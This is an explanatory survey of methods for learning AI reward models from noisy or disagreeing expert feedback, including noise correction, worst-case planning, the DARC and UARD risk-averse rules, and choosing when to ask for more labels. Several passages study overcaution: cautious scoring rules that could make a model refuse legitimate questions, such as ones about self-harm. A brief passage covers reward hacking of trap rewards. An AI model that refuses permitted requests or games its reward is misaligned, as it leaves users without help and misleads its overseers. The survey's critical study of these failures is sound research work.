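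Knowing who gave each label allows a stronger test. Suppose 30 experts each compared waiting with scanning for ten similar patients. If waiting were always better and each expert were right two-thirds of the time, an expert would choose waiting for all ten patients only 1.7% of the time, and would almost never choose a scan for all ten. If 20 experts always chose waiting and ten always chose a scan, the total would still be 200 to 100, but random mistakes could not plausibly explain this pattern. A model that estimates how much to trust each expert could still pass the test by wrongly treating the ten as people who reverse their answers.

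If each expert had judged only one patient, their identities would not help, and the developer would have to repeat questions to separate slips from settled views. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes how some patterns in disagreement disappear when a dataset drops the annotators' identifiers. It also recommends reading gaps and refusals carefully. In one dataset, much of the apparent disagreement was linked to an annotator who had left most items unlabelled. In another, annotators marked 3,411 of 211,225 entries as too unclear to judge. If experts can mark a question as unclear, they can report that it does not work, and the system doesn't have to infer this from odd answers.

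### What else could the expert have chosen?

Even a system with the right goal among its candidates can infer the wrong one if it misjudges the expert's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet that contained more. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

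A system can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a doctor wants to minimise radiation, but her clinic offers only two scans, with doses of 6 and 8 units. She chooses 6. If the system assumes her options were 0, 2 and 6, she appears to have picked the highest dose. With β = 1 and one point per unit of radiation, the odds that she wants more radiation are about 450 to 1. Situational confidence would not catch the error, because wanting more radiation explains her apparent choice very well.

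Including the 8-unit scan among the assumed options lowers the odds to 55 to 1, but they still favour the wrong conclusion. With the correct two options, the odds become 7 to 1 in favour of wanting less radiation.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grid worlds, measuring how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The typical loss was zero. The worst results came when the robot's list and the person's real options each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was only on the robot's list. The average loss was then 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's list included all the person's real options plus some unavailable ones, one of which was the best, the average loss was only 0.23. The researchers therefore suggest assuming a large set of options. They drew most of the sets at random, so the averages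 do not show how often real people's options would lead to losses.

A robot can easily detect the mistake only if someone chooses an option the robot had considered impossible. Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid the problem because the developer knows which two answers the expert saw. The problem matters more when experts write model answers, because the developer has no record of which alternatives they considered.

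### Filtering suspect judgements

Most recent methods for handling unexplained feedback in language models treat it as label noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that assumes a fixed share ε of labels is the wrong way round and corrects for it:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

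The guide puts most real noise between 5% and 20%. At 50% the formula divides by zero, because the labels contain no information.

If a share p of experts prefers A, training on this loss is equivalent to training on a share of (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With ε at 20%, an 80/20 split becomes unanimous and a 60/40 split becomes 67/33. This correction is right if a fifth of the labels are mistakes, but it removes or shrinks a real disagreement if the minority labels reflect what those experts actually prefer.

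Other methods try to find the individual labels that are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, proposed SelectiveRM, which compares each judgement with the reward model's predictions for similar answers. It leaves out a chosen share of the judgements, those that fit worst, and trains on the rest. In tests on three datasets with deliberately flipped labels, SelectiveRM reduced the squared error on unaltered test data by 11% to 36% compared with ordinary training.

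Pan and colleagues also ran an existing error detector on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the judgements in one, but 39% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons, and 48% in SHP. They present these figures as estimates of noise, but nobody checked whether the flagged judgements were mistakes. HH-RLHF pools judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, so a detector that applies a single standard may flag sound judgements. The main experiments used the three datasets with the fewest flags, where the researchers could be fairly sure that the errors were the ones they had added.

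SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels are more consistent with one another than wrong ones. The paper names deliberate manipulation as a case where this assumption could fail. It could also fail when a minority of experts consistently agree with one another. Suppose that, for a certain kind of patient, 60% of doctors favour waiting and 40% favour a scan. If the method leaves out the worst-fitting 40% of labels, it could remove every label that favours a scan.

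*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives suspect comparisons less weight instead of deleting them, but also tests this with flipped labels. *CleanRM* (2026) adds a few clean labels to noisy feedback. The choice of those labels matters a great deal, because a set taken from one school of doctors could make the other school look noisy.

### Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting

A system can limit the influence of wrong labels without identifying them. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with a large set of possible reward functions and remove those that conflict with people's comparisons. If every label had to match, a single mistake would permanently eliminate the correct function. Their method therefore collects labels in batches and allows a certain number of mismatches in each.

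With batches of ten labels and an allowance of 20%, a reward function is kept if it agrees with at least eight labels. The correct function is therefore kept as long as no batch contains more than two false labels, and the method doesn't need to identify which labels are false. To make each batch informative, the method selects only pairs on which the remaining functions disagree. In practice, it keeps a sample of 16 functions and uses a pair only if each option gets the higher reward from at least five of them.

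Xie and colleagues compared this with a standard method on simulated control tasks. A program supplied the preferences, and the researchers flipped some of them in each batch. The table shows average performance over five runs.

| Task | Standard, no false labels | Batch cutting, no false labels | Standard, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false | Using the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 | 149 |
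| Walking | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 | 473 |
| Humanoid standing up | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 | 210 |

With 30% false labels, batch cutting lost between 9% and 21% of its error-free performance, while the standard method lost between 35% and 70%. The allowance in these tests was set to the true error rate, which a developer would not normally know. In a separate walking test with 20% false labels, setting the allowance to 30% did little harm, but setting it to zero lowered performance substantially.

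The guarantee also depends on errors being spread evenly across batches. If each label independently had a 20% chance of being false, about a third of batches would contain more than two false labels, and the correct function would remain after ten batches only about 2% of the time. A developer would need to allow more false labels per batch, which would rule out fewer functions each time and so probably require more labels.

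The method assumes one correct reward, so it treats a minority's sincere choices as false labels. But it could reveal a conflict if it ruled out every reward function. Suppose ten doctors judge the same pair of answers and split six to four. Any function that scores one answer higher matches at most six labels, so allowing 20% of labels to be false would rule out all such functions. This would mean that the assumed error rate was too low or that no single reward fits. Raising the allowance to 40% would remove this warning and keep only functions that score the majority's choice higher.

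### Dissent that looks like an error

Suppose nine doctors approve an answer that recommends ibuprofen for back pain. The tenth rejects it because the patient mentioned taking a blood thinner, which is dangerous to combine with ibuprofen. In the data, this rejection looks the same as a misclick. An automatic filter that removes outliers would delete the only correct label.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked for signs of misreading in HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators classified each post and highlighted the words that justified their choice. For disputed posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive, it measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical highlights. The average was 0.586 for annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 for those who chose the same one, a difference that was not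 statistically significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. This suggests that they noticed the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. The comparison doesn't show whether those thresholds reflected cultural background or personal habit.

Filters based only on labels cannot make this distinction reliably. In one of the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues examined, no filter classified annotators as spammers or genuine more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. The researchers recommend additional evidence, such as the time spent on each task and answers to unambiguous test questions. Annotators' explanations can also help. Ivey and colleagues describe earlier work that used such explanations to separate mistakes from valid disagreement.

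A flag is therefore a better reason to review a judgement than to remove it. For the ibuprofen answer, asking the tenth doctor for a one-sentence explanation would be enough. Ignoring a puzzling push is easier to defend with a robot arm, because the robot has to keep moving and the person can push again, whereas an expert may never find out that their label was removed from a dataset.

Review takes expert time, and nobody is likely to go through all 125,334 judgements flagged in HH-RLHF. But a developer could have experts review a random 200 to estimate the share of informed dissent to within about 7 percentage points before deciding what to do with the rest.

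## How should a system act when it is unsure of the goal?

Even after experts have reviewed the suspect labels, several goals may still fit their judgements, and the system has to answer the patient. It could weight each possible goal by its probability and choose the option with the highest average reward, but *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that this ignores the uncertainty about the reward.

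Suppose two goals are equally probable. An early scan scores 10 under the first and −6 under the second, while waiting scores 1 under both. The averages are 2 and 1, so the system recommends the scan. It would do the same if it were certain that the scan was worth exactly 2. In general,

average over goals of r(plan) = r̄(plan)

where r̄ is the mean reward function. Planning with the whole posterior therefore gives the same choice as planning with that single function.

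Averaging over the possible goals takes the stakes into account. If the scan had a 90% chance of scoring 10 and a 10% chance of scoring −100, its average would be −1 and the system would choose to wait. A system that acted only on the most probable goal would recommend the scan. If the probabilities and rewards are right, there is a good argument for relying on the average alone. The case for extra caution is strongest when nobody has tested them.

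### Planning for the worst case

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function does not mention it. Inverse reward design treats the function she wrote as evidence about what she wanted in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward the robot would earn in training)

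The training map contains no lava, so Alice's choice is equally consistent with a true reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it. The posterior over lava's reward therefore stays about as wide as the prior. If that prior is centred on zero, a robot that maximises the average reward over the posterior will treat lava as neutral and drive through it whenever that is quicker.

The researchers therefore drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and had the robot choose the route whose lowest score was highest:

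chosen route = the route that maximises (minimum over sampled r of r(route))

On simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward function literally. This was also true when it had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All the methods did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that had to label every tile as dirt, grass or target.

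A harsher version takes the minimum across goals separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two tiles, worth +2 and −2 under one goal and −2 and +2 under the other. The whole route scores 0 under both goals, but the step-by-step minimums add up to −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the harsher version more reliable, probably because it doesn't need a single sampled function to include the worst case for every terrain. The harsher version is harder to defend for a panel of experts, because taking the lowest score on each criterion could combine one psychiatrist's standard for disclaimers with another's for warmth into one that nobody on the panel holds.

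### The worst case needs a baseline

Adding a constant to every score under one goal does not change which option is best under that goal, but it can change the worst-case choice. In the table, the scan is always 1 point worse than waiting under the first goal and 5 points better under the second.

| Zero point | Scan (goal 1, goal 2) | Wait (goal 1, goal 2) | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
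| Arbitrary | 1, 5 | 2, 0 | Scan |
| Waiting counts as 0 | −1, 5 | 0, 0 | Wait |
| Scanning counts as 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −5 | Scan |

The system chooses the option used as the zero point unless another option is better under every goal. Experts' comparisons cannot determine which option should be the zero point, because they give information only about differences between scores.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines. The first gives the starting position a score of 0, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. The second uses the typical features of a training route, which makes the robot try to behave as it did in training. The third compares each route with the other routes available. The second did best in a preliminary test, and the researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right baseline to depend on the situation.

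They also acknowledge that worst-case planning gives up good surprises to protect against bad ones, so a robot that avoids unknown lava will also avoid an unknown pot of gold.

### How much caution?

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the route depends on how cautious the learner is. The learner sees one expert demonstration in a grid world. It knows the reward of almost every tile, but for one tile its prior for the reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The quickest way to the goal from the bottom right corner crosses that tile, and the demonstration is consistent with either crossing it or going around.

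With the average rewards, crossing has a value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the learner crosses. When the researchers subtract two standard deviations from the rewards, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the learner takes the detour. Each standard deviation lowers the value of crossing by about 2.65, so the learner switches to the detour at roughly one standard deviation. The demonstration contains no information about whether half a standard deviation or two is the right amount to subtract.

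Caution can also sacrifice a lot for little gain. In 100 random grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximised the average return with those that maximised the average return over the worst 10% of cases under the posterior. On their scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best achievable return under the true reward. They evaluated all the policies against a slower but more accurate posterior.

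| Policy | Average return | Return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate posterior, average | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Approximate posterior, cautious | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Accurate posterior, average | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Accurate posterior, cautious | 107.7 | 62.1 |

With the approximate posterior, caution lowered the average by almost 17 points and barely changed the worst cases. The accurate posterior gave a better trade-off between the two, which suggests that the approximation described the extremes less well than the averages. The truly optimal policy had a return of −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases because it crossed areas the expert had never demonstrated, so a cautious learner would have rejected it.

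### A low quantile for language models

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious way of scoring answers with the distributional reward models described earlier. After training the models on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, they scored each answer by a low quantile of its predicted distribution instead of by its average. If an answer's 5% quantile is 1, for example, the predicted chance that its score is below 1 is only 5%.

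On test cases that paired a harmful answer with a harmless one, the cautious reward model scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. On ordinary comparisons of helpfulness, it matched people's choices 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

The likely reason is that an answer that helps with a dangerous request scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its distribution is wide and a low quantile stays close to the harsher verdict. This works even when nobody knows which standard produced each label. However, it would also favour the harsher judges if they were wrong, for example if they considered any frank answer about medication harmful. The loss of two percentage points also doesn't show how often a refusal would now score higher than a useful answer to a legitimate question.

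### The entropic value

A quantile ignores how bad the scores below it are. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use a measure that takes every rating into account but gives low ratings more weight:

V = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × rating))

β represents risk aversion. This entropic value is close to the average rating when β is near 0 and approaches the lowest rating as β becomes very high.

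Suppose three experts rate one answer 5, 5 and 1, and β is 1. The average of exp(−5), exp(−5) and exp(−1) is 0.127, so V is 2.06. If they rate another answer 3, 3 and 4, V is 3.24. The first answer has the higher average rating, 3.67 against 3.33, but a system using the entropic rule would choose the second. It would choose the first if β were below about 0.19.

The entropic value is also the result of letting an adversary reweight the experts to make the answer look as bad as possible, with a penalty for moving away from equal weights. For the ratings 5, 5 and 1, the adversary does best by putting 96% of the weight on the expert who gave the 1.

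Other cautious rules can treat the same ratings quite differently:

| Ratings | Average | Average minus two standard deviations | Entropic value, β = 1 | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 1 | 3.67 | −0.10 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | 2.39 | 3.24 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 5 | 3.67 | 1.78 | 3.34 | 3 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |

The first and third answers have the same average. Subtracting standard deviations ranks the answer that every expert rates 3 as the best of the four, even though nobody rates the third answer below 3 and one expert loves it. This happens because the rule penalises unusually high ratings as much as unusually low ones. The entropic value avoids this problem because it always increases when one rating rises and the others stay the same.

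### Choosing among finished answers

DARC applies the entropic value without any retraining. A language model generates several answers to a prompt, and the basic version of DARC picks the one with the highest V.

A second version, DARC-τ, adds a risk budget, τ. Zou and colleagues call the gap between an answer's average and its V the risk premium, which is 1.60 for the ratings 5, 5 and 1 and 0.10 for 3, 3 and 4. DARC-τ excludes answers whose premium exceeds τ, so a budget of 0.5 would exclude the first answer. If every answer exceeds the budget, DARC-τ ignores the budget and chooses among them all. In the automated tests, the researchers set τ separately for each prompt so that about a quarter of the answers met it. Because the budget was relative, DARC-τ could still choose a divisive answer if all the others were more divisive.

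The third version, DARC-ε, first finds the answers whose V is close to the best and then takes the one with the smallest spread.

For the main human test, the researchers used prompts from MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots, and had several people rate each answer on a scale up to 10. They used some people's ratings to help choose answers and other people's ratings to evaluate the chosen answers. The last column shows the average score for the worst tenth of prompts, not for the least satisfied tenth of people.

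| Method | Average rating | Spread among raters | Worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| Pessimistic training, highest average | 8.17 | 0.69 | 7.20 |
| Pessimistic training, DARC-ε | 8.15 | 0.58 | 7.60 |

On the 20% of prompts where people disagreed most, DARC-ε raised the average from 7.62 to 8.34 and cut the spread from 1.00 to 0.65. Where people disagreed least, it tied with the standard choice on 80% of prompts.

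The rise in the average is surprising, since the cautious rule is meant to give up some average quality for less disagreement. A likely explanation is that the scores used to choose answers were noisy estimates. Picking the answer with the highest average then tends to favour answers that scored too high by chance, and this is more likely for answers with widely scattered scores. Part of DARC's success may therefore come from avoiding overrated answers, which would help even if everyone wanted the same thing.

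Most developers do not have a panel to rate every answer, so DARC rewrites each answer in several ways that keep its style and measures how much a reward model's score changes. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after accounting for average score and length. Of the 20% of prompts it ranked as most disputed, 64% were also among the 20% on which people disagreed most, compared with 20% expected by chance. This makes it useful for choosing which prompts deserve human attention. But it measures how sensitive one reward model is to wording, so it could easily miss a disagreement between two schools of doctors that does not depend on wording.

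### Pessimism during training

Developers can also build caution into training. The pessimistic training in the table is a form of direct preference optimisation. For each comparison, it assumes the least favourable rate of wrong labels within a range, such as 0 to 10%.

If the policy already favours the labelled answer, the worst-case assumption is that 10% of such labels are wrong. The loss then stops falling once the implied probability for that answer reaches 90%, so the score gap cannot grow without limit. If 60% of experts prefer A and every vote is a training example, the best-fitting policy gives A a probability of 54%. If the split is closer than about 56 to 44, the policy has no preference. With a 10% error rate, the noise correction described earlier instead raises the 60% to 62.5%, because it assumes that errors have made the majority look smaller than it is.

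In the human test, pessimistic training gave a higher average score than the untrained policy but did not reduce the spread. Some of the gain may come from the additional training on preferences rather than the pessimism. The spread fell only when DARC-ε then selected among the trained policy's answers. This fits the design, because the training allows for wrong labels, while DARC directly measures how widely an answer's scores vary.

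Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes a policy discount rewards that are uncertain or disputed. The method, UARD, scores each action as

score = average value / (1 + k × (½ × model spread + ½ × annotator spread))

where k sets the strength of the penalty. The model spread is the disagreement among five separately initialised value estimates, and the annotator spread is the disagreement among three simulated people.

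Singha tested UARD in grid worlds with trap tiles that gave a tempting reward but counted against the true goal. In the largest grid, a standard method visited traps about 4,290 times and UARD 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. UARD's average observed reward was also lower, at 1.23 compared with 165.87, but much of the difference was false reward from the traps. In a smaller grid, where Singha also reports the true return, UARD improved it from −19.8 to −4.0, which is still a net loss.

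Accounting for either kind of uncertainty reduced visits to the trap. In the smaller grid, a standard learner visited it 16.2 times. Discounting by annotator spread alone reduced this to 9, by model spread alone to 4, and by both to about 0. But Singha had designed the simulated annotators to disagree about the traps. One gave traps a moderate reward, another gave them random rewards, and the third was stable. Disagreement therefore reliably indicated danger in this test, but real experts may also disagree about which available answer is best.

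The formula also has a problem with negative averages, because dividing a negative number brings it closer to zero. An action with an average of −6 and a penalty term of 2 scores −6/3 = −2, so it ranks above an action that everyone agrees is worth −3. UARD can therefore favour the disputed action when the options are harmful. Singha's proof that more uncertainty always lowers the score covers only positive averages.

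### Missing data and divided opinion

UARD adds its two kinds of uncertainty together, but the reasons for being cautious about them differ. Suppose half the experts on a panel rate an answer 5 and half rate it 1, for an average of 3. The standard error of that average is about 1 with four experts and about 0.1 with 400. Subtracting two standard errors from the average gives a score of 1.0 with four experts and 2.8 with 400. The entropic value with β = 1 is 1.68 in both cases.

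The first rule protects against a mistaken estimate. Everyone has a reason to accept it, including the experts who like the answer, because the true average might be much lower than the estimate. The caution disappears as more data comes in, and a developer can speed this up by paying for more labels.

A system that is cautious about divided opinion stays cautious even when the average is known almost exactly. The developer then knowingly accepts lower average satisfaction to spare the people who dislike the answer most. That may be right, but it requires an argument about how to treat those people, such as a rule of fairness that protects the worst-off group. Zou and colleagues distinguish this purpose from guarding against unreliable estimates, and argue that penalising spread can serve both. Mathematically it can, but evidence that an estimate was unreliable does not justify overruling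 a majority whose views are well known.

How cautious a system should be also depends on why the experts disagree. If the experts who gave a 1 believe that an answer could injure any patient who follows it, every user faces the possible harm. If they only dislike its tone, users who share their taste will be annoyed and the rest will be pleased. Both cases can produce the same ratings, so the ratings alone are not enough to decide how much caution is appropriate.

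### The harshest rater's veto

With a small panel, the entropic value gives one dissatisfied expert great power. For a panel of n experts,

V ≤ lowest rating + log(n) / β

With β at 1, a single rating of 1 limits the answer's value to 2.10 on a panel of three and to 3.30 on a panel of ten, however highly the other members rate it. The limit reaches 5, the top of a five-point scale, only when the panel has about 55 members.

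In the study of three psychiatrists, C gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries because it lacked an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Suppose A and B give such an answer a 5. Its entropic value is then 3.00. An answer with the reminder that gets a 3 from A and B and a 4 from C ranks higher, with an entropic value of 3.24, even though its average is lower (3.33 against 4.00). If C lowered the first answer's rating from 2 to 1, its average would drop by 0.33 and its entropic value by 0.94. An expert with strong convictions would therefore have more to gain from exaggerating under the entropic value than under simple averaging.

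A developer could first subtract each expert's average rating, so that C's usual 2 counts as neutral. This would stop a strict rater from dominating merely by being strict. But it would also discard the warning in C's low ratings if C was right that almost every answer lacked something essential.

The scale of the ratings also affects the result. If a developer multiplies all the ratings by ten, 5, 5 and 1 become 50, 50 and 10, and with β still at 1 the entropic value is 11.1, almost the lowest rating. Comparisons alone do not fix the scale of a distributional reward model, so the same β could produce mild caution on one prompt and near-total pessimism on another.

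Cautious rules can also favour bland answers. Three readers might rate a darkly comic story 5, 5 and 1 and a forgettable one 3, 3 and 4. The entropic rule would choose the forgettable story, even though a disappointed reader could ask for another. DARC's answers received higher average ratings in its human test, which gives no sign of this problem. But the ratings were pooled across raters, so they do not show how many individual users would have missed out on an answer they loved.

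### What counts as safe?

A chatbot can nearly always decline to answer and refer the user to a professional. Suppose raters give every refusal a 3 because it does no direct harm. With β at 1, a refusal then scores 3.00, while the answer rated 5, 5 and 1 scores 2.06. Refusal would become the usual response wherever experts strongly disagree. In the psychiatrists' study, they often did so on questions about suicide or self-harm, where turning someone away can be dangerous.

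The result depends on whether the raters take that danger into account. If psychiatrist B, who objected to safe but cold replies, gives the refusal a 1 and the other two still give it a 3, its value falls to 1.86 and the substantive answer scores higher. To find out whether caution favours refusal, a developer therefore has to ask the experts to rate refusals and to consider what the user will do next.

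A cautious rule has to specify what the system should do when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot could stay where it was, which is safe on a lawn but may not be on a road. For the patient with back pain, Dr Patel would call waiting the cautious choice, while Dr Moore would choose an immediate scan as the cautious option. Declining to answer is not neutral between them, because it leaves the patient waiting, as Dr Patel recommends, but without her list of warning signs.

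Both doctors might accept a compromise, such as having the patient wait two weeks, knowing which warning signs to watch for and with an appointment already booked. If they would not, and the system cannot ask before it acts, the developer has to decide whose idea of safety the default should follow.

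## When should the system ask, and whom?

The system can often ask before it acts instead of falling back on a default. But questions take experts' and users' time, and many answers would not change what the system does. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out a test that values a question by how much it is expected to improve a decision, minus the burden of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to language models.

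### What an answer is worth

Let V be the average reward of the best option, given what the system currently believes. Then

value of a question = average V after the answer − V now − cost of asking

In the earlier example with two equally probable goals, a scan scored 10 under goal 1 and −6 under goal 2, and waiting scored 1 under both. Without asking, the system recommends the scan, and V is 2. The table shows how much the system gains, before costs, by asking a doctor which goal is right.

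| Chance the doctor is right | V if the doctor names goal 1 | V if the doctor names goal 2 | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 (scan) | 1 (wait) | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 6.8 (scan) | 1 (wait) | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 55% | 2.8 (scan) | 1.2 (scan) | 2.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the answer changes the system's beliefs, but the scan is the best option whatever the answer, so asking gains nothing. The gain from asking also depends on the stakes. If every reward were ten times larger, every gain would be too, even though the system would be just as certain. A rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 90%" ignores the stakes.

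Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the probabilities itself, by listing what the user might want and simulating the answers to each possible question. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The method needs no confidence threshold, but someone still has to decide how much the user's time matters relative to a correct diagnosis.

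It also looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too early. In the example, one answer from a doctor who is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, so the system would not ask. Two independent answers from such doctors are worth about 0.15, because the system would switch to waiting if both named the second goal.

### Another label or a different question?

Suppose a developer wants to give the answer that most doctors prefer, and initially considers every possible split equally likely. After one vote for A and one for B, the developer can expect either answer to satisfy 50% of doctors. One more vote would raise the expected share for the leading answer to 60%. After 150 votes for each answer, one more would raise it to only 50.2%, and even unlimited votes would raise it to only about 52.3%. By then the developer has almost no uncertainty left about how doctors are split, but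 nearly half of them would still prefer the answer that wasn't chosen.

Now suppose that half the doctors pictured a patient with a history of cancer and half pictured one without, and that they would all agree if they knew the patient's history. Asking the patient whether they have had cancer would raise the share of satisfied doctors from 50% to 100%.

The right question therefore depends on the cause of the split:

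| Cause | Useful question | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | Which answer do you prefer? | More experts |
| Missing facts about the case | Have you ever had cancer? | The patient |
| Different beliefs about outcomes | How many tumours do early scans find? | Someone with the records |
| Different standards | Which standard applies here? | The patient, or whoever is responsible for the service |

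To find the cause of a disagreement, a developer can ask a few experts on each side for their reasons. The developer can also ask for reasons when the system cannot explain feedback, as discussed earlier. The reasons may be partly rationalisations, but they only need to suggest what to ask next.

Many apparent conflicts disappear at this stage. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators classified their own disagreements. They had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the label. After they corrected errors and identified equally correct answers, agreement was at least 72% for every label. Most remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment, which the annotators usually still considered valid.

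*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested whether it helps to choose a remedy according to whether individual raters are unsure or the group disagrees. Crowdworkers rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of comments, using a tool that measured each person's uncertainty separately from disagreement within the group. Extra context reduced uncertainty about the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21% for word pairs and 26% for comments. For the most disputed tenth, guidelines written after a discussion reduced disagreement by 22% and 11%. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%, possibly because people who had been unsure became confident in different answers.

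### Routing comparisons by ensemble disagreement

Most automated methods for deciding when to ask only choose where to request another label. For example, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) sends some comparisons to a stronger judge, called the oracle, and lets a reward model label the rest.

In AERO, the policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each of 20 small scoring networks chooses the answer it scores highest. The entropy of these choices measures how much the networks disagree. It is 0 if all 20 choose the same answer and 0.69 if they divide evenly between two. In every batch of 128 prompts, an automatic threshold separates high-entropy prompts from low-entropy ones. The oracle judges a pair of answers for each high-entropy prompt. For the others, the ensemble of networks labels the pair it is most confident about. The policy learns from both kinds of label, but the ensemble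 learns only from the oracle's.

The table compares AERO with online DPO, which queries the oracle for every prompt, and with SEA, the closest earlier method. It gives each trained model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with the number of oracle queries in brackets.

| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
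| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO did at least as well as SEA with 30% to 40% fewer queries. A version that sent the same share of prompts to the oracle at random did worse, so the choice of prompts mattered. The ensemble's own labels, which needed no oracle queries, matched the oracle's on 76.4% of 6,381 pairs.

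AERO also discards pairs it treats as intrinsically ambiguous. It averages the entropy of the individual networks' predictions and drops a pair if the average exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a predicted preference between about 29% and 71%. If a profession splits 60/40 on a comparison and the ensemble has learned this accurately, AERO will drop the comparison, so this kind of expert disagreement will reach neither the oracle nor the policy.

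The tests could not reveal this drawback, because the oracle was a reward model that always gave the same label to the same pair. Any ambiguity was in the ensemble, which had not yet learned to predict the oracle's labels. With human labels, the filter might not even single out the contested pairs. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on every MultiPref label had a confidence of about two-thirds on both contested and agreed pairs, which falls inside AERO's band.

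The filter removed only about 5.5% of the training comparisons and improved results slightly, so a developer would lose little by setting those pairs aside instead of discarding them. If the networks all predict a 60/40 split, another vote is unlikely to help, but asking experts on both sides for their reasons might.

### Conflicts between the reward model and the language model

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, request feedback where the reward model conflicts with the language model it is about to train. They sample several answers to a prompt and compare each answer's reward with its log-probability under the language model:

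conflict = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

Standardised values are measured in standard deviations from the average for that prompt. If an answer's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 0.5 below, the conflict is 2. A second measure compares how the two models rank the answers, and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. People give feedback on prompts with high average conflict and poor agreement in ranking, and this feedback improves the reward model.

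A conflict between the language model and the reward model may show that one has learned something the other has not, or that neither has learned the subject. For a safety test, the researchers trained the language model on seven categories of harm and the reward model on eight, with one in common. Neither was trained on the remaining five of the dataset's 19 categories. The researchers used stronger reward models and GPT-4o in place of human judges.

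With feedback from the stronger reward models, the best results were:

| Training | Safety score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra feedback | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Feedback on random answers | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Feedback on conflicting answers | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Selecting answers by conflict worked better than selecting the same number at random. Liu and colleagues also found that a stricter conflict threshold gave better results with less feedback, which they take as evidence that the sharpest conflicts matter most. But when they cut the feedback for random selection by the same amount, its safety score also improved, from 2.27 to −0.64 (lower is better), so something other than the choice of answers must explain part of the trend.

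The conflict score can also be wrong. Long answers have low log-probabilities, so a good long answer may look like a conflict. If two models have both learned the majority's view, they will agree on an answer that divides doctors, and the system will not ask the doctors about it.

### Whom to ask

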